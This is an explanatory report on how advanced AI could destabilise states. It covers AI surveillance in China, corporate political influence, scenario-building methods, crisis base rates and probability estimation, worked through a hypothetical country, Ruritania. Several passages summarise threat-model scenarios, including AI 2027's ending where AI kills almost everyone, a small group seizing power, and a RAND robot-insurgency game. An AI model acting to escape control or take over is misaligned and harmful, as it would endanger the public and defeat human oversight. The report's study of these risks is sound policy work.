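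Finding out whether the AI worked was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The places with the most AI may therefore also have the most protests, even if it works. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly the same kind of weather affected protests in different prefectures, the administrative areas below a province. In an invented example, weather that favours protest raises the number of incidents from 10 to 16 in a prefecture whose police have little AI, and from 20 to 22 in one whose police have a lot. The second prefecture still has more protests, but the weather added only 2 incidents there, compared with 6 in the first.

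They found that pattern. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, which suggests that police use of AI mattered, not just how rich or modern the prefecture was.

This is good evidence that AI can suppress unrest, and it comes from a government's actual use of the technology. But the data come from news reports, so if censorship became stricter in the same places, the fall in protests would look larger than it was. The technology was also much narrower than today's general-purpose systems, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

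The study also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won police contracts in places with above-median recent unrest were producing about 49 percent more software products two years later, including commercial ones, and were three times as likely to start exporting. A government that suppresses protest with AI may therefore help develop products that other governments can buy.

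Citizens may be no better off when there are fewer protests. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) compared Chinese counties as they acquired digital surveillance systems. After adopting them, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This supports Drago and Laine's fear that rulers who are safer from revolt will do less for their people.

Repression may also cause instability later. In *Now Out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argues that almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe because people hide their opposition while it is dangerous, so neither the rulers nor the citizens know how many would join a revolt. A small protest can then show people that they are not alone, and a regime that looked secure can fall within weeks. East Germany's government fell despite having one of the most thorough secret police forces in history.

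AI surveillance might have the same weakness, or it might detect hidden opposition better than informers did. Protests in China suggest that it does not prevent every surprise. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, people in many cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. No one has yet shown whether AI surveillance makes such upheavals rarer, or whether it makes those that still occur larger.

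### From market share to control of policy

Vincent and colleagues argue that AI makes it easy to extract value from anything people publish, so those who produce information earn less and those with the most computing power and capital earn more. They see no natural limit to this concentration of earnings, and propose that writers, researchers and other producers bargain collectively with AI companies. Companies are still far from that extreme. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

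A company could have most of the AI market and still have no say over the law. Several steps separate the two, and each needs its own evidence. In 2026 there was plenty of evidence of political spending. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a super PAC (an American committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that began with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation. The money came from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

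The spending achieved less than its donors probably hoped. By October 2026, the committee had reported a quarter with no new donations, and groups campaigning for AI safety had become a major source of election money. Hashim and Irwin point out that voters wanted AI regulated.

*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that in September, AI company leaders and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish them. The companies could welcome these terms, which are consistent with corporate influence, but Trump had opposed stricter AI rules before and might have chosen the same policy without any lobbying. Earlier drafts, or testimony from officials who had wanted something stricter, would help settle whether the companies influenced the policy.

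| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A large market share brings lasting profits | Profits stay high after rivals cut prices | Weak: Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" |
| The company turns profits into political pressure | Donation and lobbying records, or ministries that cannot replace its AI | Strong for spending, although investors supplied much of the money |
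| Officials change policy as a result | Officials with the company's support vote differently from similar officials without it | Unclear |
| Later governments cannot change it back | A new government tries to regulate the company and fails | None |
| The company or its allies take power outside the rules | They cancel an election or defy a court | None |

The last two steps separate ordinary lobbying from control of the state. Standard Oil at its height refined about 90 percent of America's oil and had great influence over politicians. Yet when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, the company complied. Whether an AI company obeyed a similar order would be a much better test of who was in control than its market share or donations.

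## Building scenarios that combine the routes

Analysts use scenarios to explore how the routes could combine. Ruritania's dismissed call-centre staff would be too few to reach the threshold of 100,000 protesters on their own, but the job losses would also reduce tax revenue. If the government then cut pensions, and a false story convinced pensioners that worse was coming, far more people would have a reason to protest. A diagram of the labour route alone would leave the pensioners out.

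### Choosing a method

The simplest method is a two-by-two matrix. An analyst picks two important uncertainties, gives each two outcomes and describes the four resulting futures. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for example, bases its futures on how AI advances and how workers' skills develop. A matrix suits a first discussion because people can remember it. But it leaves out every other uncertainty, so a country deep in debt would get the same four futures as one with no debt.

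Morphological analysis can handle many uncertainties, so it suits a problem in which several routes may interact. The analyst lists the important factors, gives each a few possible states, and removes combinations that make no sense. The remaining combinations are snapshots that don't show the order of events. A government that borrowed before a panic looks the same as one that borrowed after it, although the first probably paid much less interest.

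A detailed narrative puts the events of a scenario in order. Writing down what happens each month is a good way to find missing steps, and it helps officials imagine what they would have to do on a particular day. But a narrative leaves out the other ways each step could have gone.

A macroeconomic stress scenario applies a shock to a model of the economy, as the OECD and Bloomberg did with a fall in AI share prices. It is the best choice for judging how large a loss might be, or whether banks could absorb it. It leaves out most of politics, since a model of output and interest rates cannot show whether a government would fall.

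Games with human players are useful for questions about decisions under pressure, such as what information ministers would lack and whom they would call. But a game with a dozen officials leaves out most of the people whose reactions matter, so it cannot show how a group such as two million pensioners would behave.

### How one team got from 512 combinations to five scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses morphological analysis to build five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels that has also published its working method. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for policy and were as independent of one another as possible. They include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its rivals, and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement.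 Each has two possible outcomes, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

The team then looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes to remove, and describes four:

- An escalating AI race between the United States and China in which AI has not sped up AI research. The team thought this unrealistic.
- No such speed-up, and no reliable way to make very capable AI share its developer's goals. The team thought the second problem would matter less if AI stayed weaker.
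- One developer far ahead and a narrow American lead over China, without an international agreement. The team thought these could not all be true.
- Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. The team considered this plausible but less useful to policymakers.

These four removals alone would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Readers should not treat the number of surviving combinations as a probability, because the last removal takes out a quarter of all combinations, and those are among the more peaceful ones. The published rule also contains a mistake. The pair of codes it lists for removal stands for open models *with* misuse, the reverse of what the text describes. Writing each pair out in words makes such mistakes easier to catch.

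The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, drafted them year by year and showed them to 20 outside experts. The drafters had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers pointed out that it might settle into a long standoff, so the published version has both endings. The five final scenarios, each with two endings, are a plateau in AI's abilities, dominance by a few companies, international diplomacy, an arms race, and a take-off in which AI rapidly improves itself.

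The team excluded job losses because they follow from other factors, and a public backlash and a global economic crisis because they come earlier in the causal chain. That is reasonable for a study of how AI will develop, but an analyst of instability needs those factors and should use the team's method with a list that includes them.

### Six factors for Ruritania

The official who worries about Ruritania might choose one factor for each of the five routes and a sixth for the government's response:

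| Factor, up to the end of 2029 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre jobs lost | Under 20,000 | 20,000 to 80,000 | Over 80,000 |
| New government borrowing | Cheap | Expensive | Unavailable |
| Longest failure of payments | Hours | Days | Weeks |
| False stories about the government | Few believe them | A large minority do | Most people do |
| Control of the state | Courts and elections decide | The government defies some rulings | A small group rules outside the law |
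| Benefits for dismissed staff | Twelve months | Six months | None |

Six factors with three states each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many to examine one at a time. Checking pairs of states is quicker. Six factors form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, which makes 135 checks.

A government that cannot borrow would struggle to pay twelve months of benefits, so the analyst can rule out that pair of states. Doing so removes 81 combinations, because the other four factors can each take any of three states (3⁴ = 81). Lenders would also be unlikely to offer cheap loans to a country whose payments had failed for weeks, and ruling out that pair removes another 81 combinations, leaving 567.

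Analysts can easily remove too many pairs. A country with little debt could suffer heavy job losses and still borrow cheaply, though that combination may look odd. The analyst should remove a pair only for a reason that a sceptical colleague would accept. Three states can also be inconsistent together even when each pair is consistent. Ruritania might afford twelve months of benefits at high interest rates, or after 80,000 dismissals, but not under both conditions. Checking every triplet would take 540 judgments, so most analysts check only the ones that look doubtful.

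Hundreds of combinations will remain, and the analyst needs only a few that differ enough to call for different preparations. Four might do:

- **Ordinary future.** Between 20,000 and 80,000 jobs go, borrowing is expensive, benefits last six months, payments fail only for hours, few people believe false stories, and courts and elections still decide who governs.
- **Shared gains.** Few jobs go, borrowing is cheap and benefits last a year, though a large minority believe false stories. The rest is as in the ordinary future.
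- **Debt spiral.** Over 80,000 jobs go, nobody will lend the government more, and most people believe false stories. The rest is as in the ordinary future.
- **Takeover.** Payments fail for weeks, benefits stop, most people believe a false account of the cause, and a small group uses the emergency to seize power. The rest is as in the ordinary future.

Any two of these scenarios differ in at least three factors. If two differed in only one, the analyst could treat them as versions of the same scenario.

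### What the published exercises were for

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company month by month as it automates AI research. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone. In the other, a small committee controls the most powerful AI, an outcome close to the concentration of power that Forethought fears. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant the scenario as a forecast, whereas most of the other teams say explicitly that theirs are not predictions.

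The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a workshop with the Canadian government in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes how the organisers combined five paths for AI's abilities, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition. They chose five of the 30 combinations, deliberately favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them.

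The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It concentrates on what AI could do, so a government would have to add the economic and political consequences itself. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five scenarios that cover jobs, security, adoption and relations between states as well as AI's abilities.

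RAND, an American research organisation, runs crisis games in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI emergency. Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the scenarios, a robot insurgency, which RAND ran four times.

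In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written for investors, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah imagine a memo from June 2028. By then, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

| Exercise | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Forecast the arrival of AI that surpasses people | Detailed narrative with two endings |
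| CIGI | Alert security officials to neglected risks | Three factors, 30 combinations, five scenarios |
| OECD | Show governments the range of possible AI progress | Trends, expert interviews and four scenarios |
| UK government | Give departments a shared basis for testing policies | Six factors and five scenarios |
| RAND | Practise decisions in a crisis | Repeated games with human players |
| Citrini Research | Make investors consider a neglected risk | Narrative in the form of a future memo |

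Some of these scenarios are already out of date. The CIGI and OECD sets each include one in which progress stalls and AI in 2030 is still at about its 2025 level, but AI has already passed that level.

The exercises are also less independent than they look. The outside experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Kokotajlo, Cass-Beggs, Hobbs and Docherty, as well as Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups. If several of these teams describe the same danger, they may have persuaded one another.

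There is little evidence about whether any of this work has improved decisions. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it changed a policy. The CIGI workshop produced recommendations, but they have had no reported effect on Canadian policy so far. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, its scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Government Office for Science reports that British departments have widely used its earlier scenarios to test policies, but it doesn't report whether those policies turned out better.

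In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues found that in RAND's games, international negotiations were too slow during the simulated crisis and governments depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. A government can act on both findings without believing the simulated crisis is likely. It is unclear whether any government has done so.

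Citrini's story may have had the most visible effect. It described trouble for companies like American Express and DoorDash. On the Monday after it appeared, American Express shares fell about 7 percent and DoorDash shares nearly 7 percent, while the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the week's dip may have been the first caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". Other news also moves shares, so nobody can say how much of the fall the story caused.

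### A combined scenario, and where it turns

Two of the British government's scenarios start from the same level of AI ability and end very differently. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment is stable. In "Transformation Economy", only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, tax revenue falls while welfare costs rise, and people hold large protests against AI. AI's abilities alone therefore do not decide the outcome. The debt spiral in Ruritania shows how one economic assumption could decide it. All the figures are invented.

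In early 2027 foreign clients switch to AI agents, and the call centres dismiss 90,000 people, who stay out of work for a year. The government loses $360 million in taxes ($4,000 per worker) and pays $270 million in benefits ($500 a month per worker for six months). Ruritania already has heavy debts, and lenders grow nervous. They renew $10 billion of old loans at 8 percent instead of 5, which costs another $300 million a year in interest, and they refuse to lend more. To fill the $930 million gap, the government cuts its $8 billion pension budget by 12 percent.

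Then a fake recording spreads in which the finance minister seems to say that pensions will stop altogether in June. Few people would have believed it a year earlier, but pensioners have just lost money the government had promised them. Many withdraw their savings. Lenders see the withdrawals and demand even higher interest, so the government announces another cut, which makes the recording seem genuine. Two million Ruritanians draw a pension. If one in 20 marches in the capital, the crowd reaches 100,000 even if no call-centre workers join.

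A variant of this scenario changes only one assumption, that Ruritania had arranged an emergency credit line with its neighbours before the dismissals began. The credit line reassures its other lenders, who renew the old debt at 5 percent, and the government borrows the missing $630 million. The same 90,000 people lose their jobs and the same recording spreads. But pensions arrive in full on 1 June, and anyone who believed the recording can see that it was wrong. Dismissed staff hold marches of a few thousand people, and the government loses the next election, which is ordinary political change.

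The two versions diverge when lenders decide whether to keep lending, months before anyone fakes a recording. In this scenario, a loan arranged early does more to counter the false story than a fact-checker could do later. A different scenario, in which the recording concerned a secret that nobody could check, might support the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a minister now proposes to pay dismissed staff for twelve months instead of six. This would cost an extra $270 million:

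| | Lenders refuse | Credit line in place |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with six months of benefits | $930 million | $630 million |
| Gap with twelve months of benefits | $1,200 million | $900 million |
| How the government pays for twelve months | Pension cut rises from 12 to 15 percent | Borrows at 5 percent, for $45 million a year in interest |

The policy protects 90,000 people at a cost the country can manage if it has the credit line. Otherwise, the policy takes more money from two million pensioners, the people most likely to protest. The minister can see that the government should secure the credit line before promising the benefits, even without knowing which scenario will occur. Scenarios are most useful for this kind of check, which the Government Office for Science calls stress-testing a policy.

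### How scenarios mislead

Adding details to a scenario cannot make it more likely, because each detail is one more thing that has to happen, but it often makes the scenario feel more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, so the whole scenario seemed more believable.

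Citrini's memo has the same appeal, because its unemployment rate of 10.2 percent sounds like a measurement. The memo's preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, clearly warned readers that the memo was "a scenario, not a prediction". Such labels may not stop people from treating a detailed story as a likely one.

Writing several scenarios can still lead people to overestimate how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports asking specialists to imagine in detail different futures for countries such as Canada. Afterwards they gave many of those futures higher probabilities, and their estimates for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more affected than those with one big theory, probably because they could find a plausible path to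 almost any outcome.

A set of scenarios can also lack an ordinary future. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" because even existing AI will change work and culture. That may be right, but work can change a great deal while governments and banks carry on. If every scenario in a set ends in upheaval, readers may conclude that some upheaval is inevitable. The Government Office for Science added the "Augmented Growth" scenario to its new set partly for balance.

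The main complaint against Citrini was that it left out adaptation. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a reply by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight argued that if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, demand would drive up the price of computing power until some workers cost less than AI. He also argued that the owners of AI would spend or invest their profits, which would create demand elsewhere.

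Both points are good reasons to expect a slower and milder process than the one Citrini describes. The point about profits is weaker for a country like Ruritania, where much of the profit would go to foreign companies. Citrini's readers also asked why the US Federal Reserve would not simply support spending. Others in the online discussion replied that it could, but might act too late or do too little.

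The British scenarios deliberately leave out new UK government policy so that officials can add their own and see what changes. This makes them useful for testing policies but poor descriptions of what will probably happen. For example, the unemployment in "Transformation Economy" is a condition for testing policies against, not a government forecast.

Defenders of scenarios reply that their purpose is to prepare people for more than one future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI within five years would justify having plans. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker suggested that the persuasiveness of vivid stories can be useful, because it makes overconfident planners take seriously futures they would otherwise dismiss. This is a fair defence when preparation is cheap. Ruritania's credit line costs little if nobody draws on it, so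 the official can recommend it without knowing how likely the debt spiral is. But a scenario alone cannot justify setting aside $1 billion that could otherwise pay for hospitals.

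## Putting probabilities on a route

An official deciding whether to spend $1 billion guarding against a debt spiral like Ruritania's needs some idea of how likely one is. Analysts usually start with the base rate, which is how often similar crises have occurred in comparable countries, and then estimate how much AI would change it. Starting with AI makes it easy to blame AI for every crisis in the scenario, even though coups, riots and bank failures were happening long before AI.

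### How often crises happen

Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes of political instability between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (each is one country observed for one year). That is a rate of 1.9 percent a year. If the risk is the same every year, a country's chance of at least one episode in three years is 1 − 0.981³, or 5.6 percent.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. VOA's *Coups in Africa*, using later data, gives 492 attempts up to October 2023. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports almost the same total over more than 12,000 country-years, which works out at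 about four attempts, two of them successful, per 100 country-years.

Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup leaves out much of the power route. They excluded 52 cases in which a chief executive seized extra powers, so they would not count a case like President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea. They also require the plotters to belong to the state, which would rule out the head of an AI company with a private force. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers a wider range of events, including 281 conspiracies, and lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, nearly twice as many as Powell and Thyne. The base rate an analyst takes from either dataset therefore depends on how that dataset defines a coup.

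The standard source on banking crises is Laeven and Valencia's *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2020). It records a crisis when a country's banking system is in serious distress and the government takes at least three of six major measures, such as nationalising important banks or guaranteeing their debts. Very large losses can also be enough by themselves. It lists 151 crises between 1970 and 2017, or about 2 percent per country per year if spread over 160 countries.

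However, banking crises come in waves. Laeven and Valencia found that they rarely strike one country alone, and only four of the 151 began in 2011 or later. The average of 2 percent is therefore too high for most years and far too low for a year like 2008. A slump in AI investment would affect many countries at once, so years with many crises are a better guide to what might follow.

Unrest is the hardest outcome to count. In *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*, Barrett, Appendino and colleagues (2020) built a monthly index for the IMF from articles about protests and riots in large American, British and Canadian news outlets. It covers 130 countries, and they treat sharp spikes as unrest events. They scale the index to each country's average, so it can show when unrest in France is unusually high but can't be used to compare the level of unrest in France with that in Kenya.

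The threshold for counting something as an event can also be quite low. *Reported Social Unrest Index* (Barrett, 2024) includes climate protests before the Dutch election of November 2023 among its events. The Ruritanian official's threshold, 100,000 people in the capital on five days in a month, is much higher. The official would do better to count how often crowds of that size have gathered in countries like Ruritania.

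### Choosing the comparison group

A worldwide average may be a poor guide to any particular country. Goldstone and colleagues' model, built to separate risky countries from safe ones, uses only four facts: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring states have armed conflicts, and whether the government discriminates against a minority. Using data from two years earlier, it correctly classified over 80 percent of both the countries that became unstable and those that did not.

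That does not mean a country the model marks as risky has an 80 percent chance of instability. The researchers built the model by comparing each country that became unstable with three stable ones from the same region and year. This kept the model from simply learning which regions are more troubled, but it also made a quarter of the sample unstable, compared with about 2 percent of real country-years.

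A later test gives more realistic figures. Goldstone and colleagues ranked almost every country by its estimated risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only data from earlier years, and then checked what had happened:

| Estimated risk | Country-years | Became unstable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 251 | 18 | 7.2 percent |
| All others | 995 | 3 | 0.3 percent |
| Total | 1,246 | 21 | 1.7 percent |

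The model's highest-risk group included 18 of the 21 crises, but 233 of the group's 251 country-years stayed stable. Ruritania's starting point is therefore about 7 percent a year if it belongs in that group and 0.3 percent if it does not, a 24-fold difference before accounting for any effect of AI. A narrower group resembles the country more closely but contains fewer crises. The 0.3 percent figure is based on three crises, and one more would have raised it by a third.

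Probability estimates also depend on the period the data cover. VOA's figures show 39 coup attempts in Africa from 2000 to 2019, about two a year, and 14 between 2020 and October 2023, nearly four a year. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the Goldstone model and found that its accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the period its creators had used to test it. It did relatively poorly in later years, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 were not the only reason. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If those causes changed that much without advanced AI, an analyst cannot assume that they will stay the same with it.

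More data and newer methods do not remove this problem. The machine-learning model in *Forecasting Social Unrest* (Redl and Hlatshwayo, 2021) used more than 340 indicators for 125 countries and correctly forecast the next year's unrest about two-thirds of the time. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* reports much better results, but it counts 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, or 11.4 percent. That is six times the rate that Goldstone and colleagues found, probably mostly because it defines instability more broadly. Its best model scored 0.95 on a measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect, but a model can rank countries well and still give each one a probability twice as high as it should be.

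### What AI adds

AI's contribution is the difference between the risk with AI's effects and the risk without them:

added risk = probability of a crisis with the possible AI shock − probability without it

Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of a crisis next year if there is no AI shock. There is a 20 percent chance of a shock, such as sudden mass layoffs, and the shock would double the risk to 4 percent. The total risk is then:

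(0.8 × 2 percent) + (0.2 × 4 percent) = 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 percent

AI adds 0.4 percentage points, or a sixth of the total. This is only half of the 0.8 points for crises that follow an AI shock, because the other half would have happened anyway. For the same reason, we could not conclude from a single crisis after mass layoffs that AI had caused it.

AI might also make crises less likely. If faster growth cut the risk from 2 to 1.8 percent in the years without a shock, the total would be (0.8 × 1.8) + (0.2 × 4) = 2.24 percent, and AI's net contribution would fall to 0.24 percentage points. An analyst who counts only the dangers will overstate the effect. The analyst must also define "without AI". A world with no advanced AI is very different from one in which companies adopt it slowly enough to avoid layoffs, and only the second is still an option for governments.

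### Multiplying along a chain

The example took the 20 percent and the doubling as given. One way to estimate such figures is to work along the route and ask how likely each link is if all the earlier ones have happened. This is called a conditional probability. For Ruritania's labour route up to the end of 2029, with invented figures:

| Link | Chance if the earlier links hold | Chance of getting this far |
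|---|---|---|
| Call centres dismiss over 80,000 staff | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Most stay poorer for at least six months | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| They hold large protests against the government | 30 percent | 6 percent |
| Police kill protesters | 40 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Crowds pass the official's threshold | 25 percent | 0.6 percent |

The probability of each step should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Police may rarely kill anyone at a typical Ruritanian march, but this march would involve thousands of angry people who have been poor for six months. An analyst who used the rate for all marches would get a probability that was much too low.

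The 0.6 percent also covers only one path. Crowds might pass the threshold without any killings. If the chance of that is 5 percent, it adds 6 × 0.6 × 0.05, or about 0.2 percent. The layoffs might instead lead to a pension cut that pensioners protest. If the layoffs have a 20 percent chance of leading to a cut, and the cut has a 15 percent chance of leading to mass protest, that path adds 40 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 1.2 percent. Together the three paths come to just under 2 percent, more than three times the original figure.

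Estimates for long chains are also biased low because people hesitate to call anything 98 percent likely and write down 90 instead. Over ten links, 90 percent at each gives 35 percent overall, while 98 percent gives 82. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him an even chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Trump's win does not by itself prove the forecast wrong, but Silver later criticised his own reasoning. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.

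Vivid scenarios, by contrast, tend to push estimates up. Analysts can check for both biases by estimating the outcome twice, once along the chain and once from the base rate, without looking at the first answer while working out the second. If the chain gives 0.6 percent and the base rate suggests 5 percent, the analyst has to find out whether the chain leaves out other paths or most of the risk has nothing to do with AI.

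### Combining routes

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that AI will cause a crisis within three years at 3 percent through the labour route, 2 percent through the financial route and 1 percent through the information route. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one crisis is 1 minus the chance that none occurs:

1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 5.9 percent

Simply adding the three gives 6 percent, which is close enough when the numbers are this small. But these routes are probably not independent, because one burst of progress in AI could drive all of them. Suppose that such a burst has a 20 percent chance of happening and that no route leads to a crisis without it. To keep the same overall figures, the three routes must then have probabilities of 15, 10 and 5 percent if the burst occurs:

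| | Independent routes | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one crisis | 5.9 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Two or more | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| At least one, if the burst occurs | – | 27 percent |

The common cause slightly lowers the chance of at least one crisis, because crises tend to occur together, but it makes two or more crises about five times as likely. In the extreme case, where the smaller routes operate only when the largest does, the chance of at least one crisis falls to 3 percent. For these three figures, that chance must therefore lie between 3 and 6 percent.

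Those limits apply only if each probability allows for the effects of the other routes. In Ruritania's debt spiral, the fake recording mattered because the government had already cut pensions. An analyst who assumed nothing else had gone wrong would have underestimated the probability of the information route, and the combined probability could then exceed 6 percent.

### Asking forecasters

No dataset gives the probability that Ruritanian pensioners will believe a fake recording, so an analyst has to ask experts for their judgment. Structured elicitation works better than an ordinary meeting, where people tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. Each expert first privately estimates the probability of a precisely defined event. The experts then see one another's estimates and reasons without names, discuss them and make a second private estimate, and the organiser combines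 the results. Numbers are better than words such as "likely", which people interpret very differently.

The method of combining experts' estimates can change the answer. If five experts say 1, 2, 2, 5 and 30 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 8 percent. The median does not depend on how high the fifth estimate is, so using it is a mistake if that expert knows something the others do not. The organiser should choose the method before seeing the estimates and publish all five.

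Good forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49.

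IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, ran the largest test of these methods. In its tournaments, held between 2011 and 2015, teams forecast hundreds of events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other university teams after two years. The project gave a randomly chosen group of its volunteers a short training in probability, which improved their accuracy by roughly 10 percent. It also put the best 2 percent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams, and they continued to forecast well in later years.

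Most of those questions had answers within a year, and many concerned fairly common events. Forecasts of a crisis with a probability of 2 percent are much harder to score. Suppose two people each forecast 100 country-years in which two crises occur. One always says 2 percent and averages a Brier score of 0.0196. The other always says zero and averages 0.0200, which is almost as good, even though that forecast called both crises impossible. A logarithmic score would separate them clearly because it heavily penalizes a forecast of zero for an event that happens.

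Even three decades of data would barely be enough to tell whether AI had raised a country's annual risk of a crisis from 2 percent to 2.4. In 4,900 country-years, or about 30 years for 160 countries, an analyst would expect 98 crises at the lower rate and 118 at the higher, and chance alone often moves such a count by 10 in either direction. Forecasters can be tested much sooner on the early steps in a route, such as whether call-centre employment will fall by a fifth before 2028.

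The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has developed a way to choose such questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers asked 24 AI experts and superforecasters which nearer events would most change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and obtained 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction with and without each event. By their estimates, the average question due to be settled by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This figure measures how much the forecasters expect to learn from the answers, and nobody yet knows whether they are right. The method would suit instability equally well. For example, if the official would put the risk of mass protest at 2 percent whether or not call-centre employment collapses, there is little reason to forecast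 call-centre employment.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts relevant to the first link of the labour route: when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Unrest could begin earlier, because AI could put many people out of work long before it outperformed strong professionals in all these occupations. The dates matter more for versions of the power route in which AI replaces a whole civil service.

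Such dates may also be too late. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which suggests that people with a good record of forecasting elections and wars may still forecast AI poorly.

### Finding the inputs that matter

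A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see how far the answer moves. In the earlier example, AI's added risk is the baseline, times the chance of a shock, times the increase in risk that the shock causes, which gives 2 percent × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 points. The baselines below come from the groups in the Goldstone test, and the other ranges are invented:

| Input | Low value | High value | Added risk, in points |
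|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.3 percent | 7 percent | 0.06 to 1.4 |
| Chance of an AI shock | 5 percent | 40 percent | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Effect of the shock | Risk rises by a fifth | Risk quadruples | 0.08 to 1.2 |

The chance of a shock matters least here, although most of the public argument about AI is about it. The analyst would learn more by deciding which countries Ruritania resembles and studying what sudden layoffs have done to them. Past cases can at least narrow the range of answers to both questions.

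Changing one input at a time can make an estimate look more robust than it is. With all three inputs at their low values, AI adds 0.003 points, and with all three at their high values it adds 8.4. Neither extreme is likely if the inputs are unrelated, but they may be related. For example, a shock may do more damage in a country that is already fragile. An analyst who thinks so should vary those two inputs together.

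### When one number is misleading

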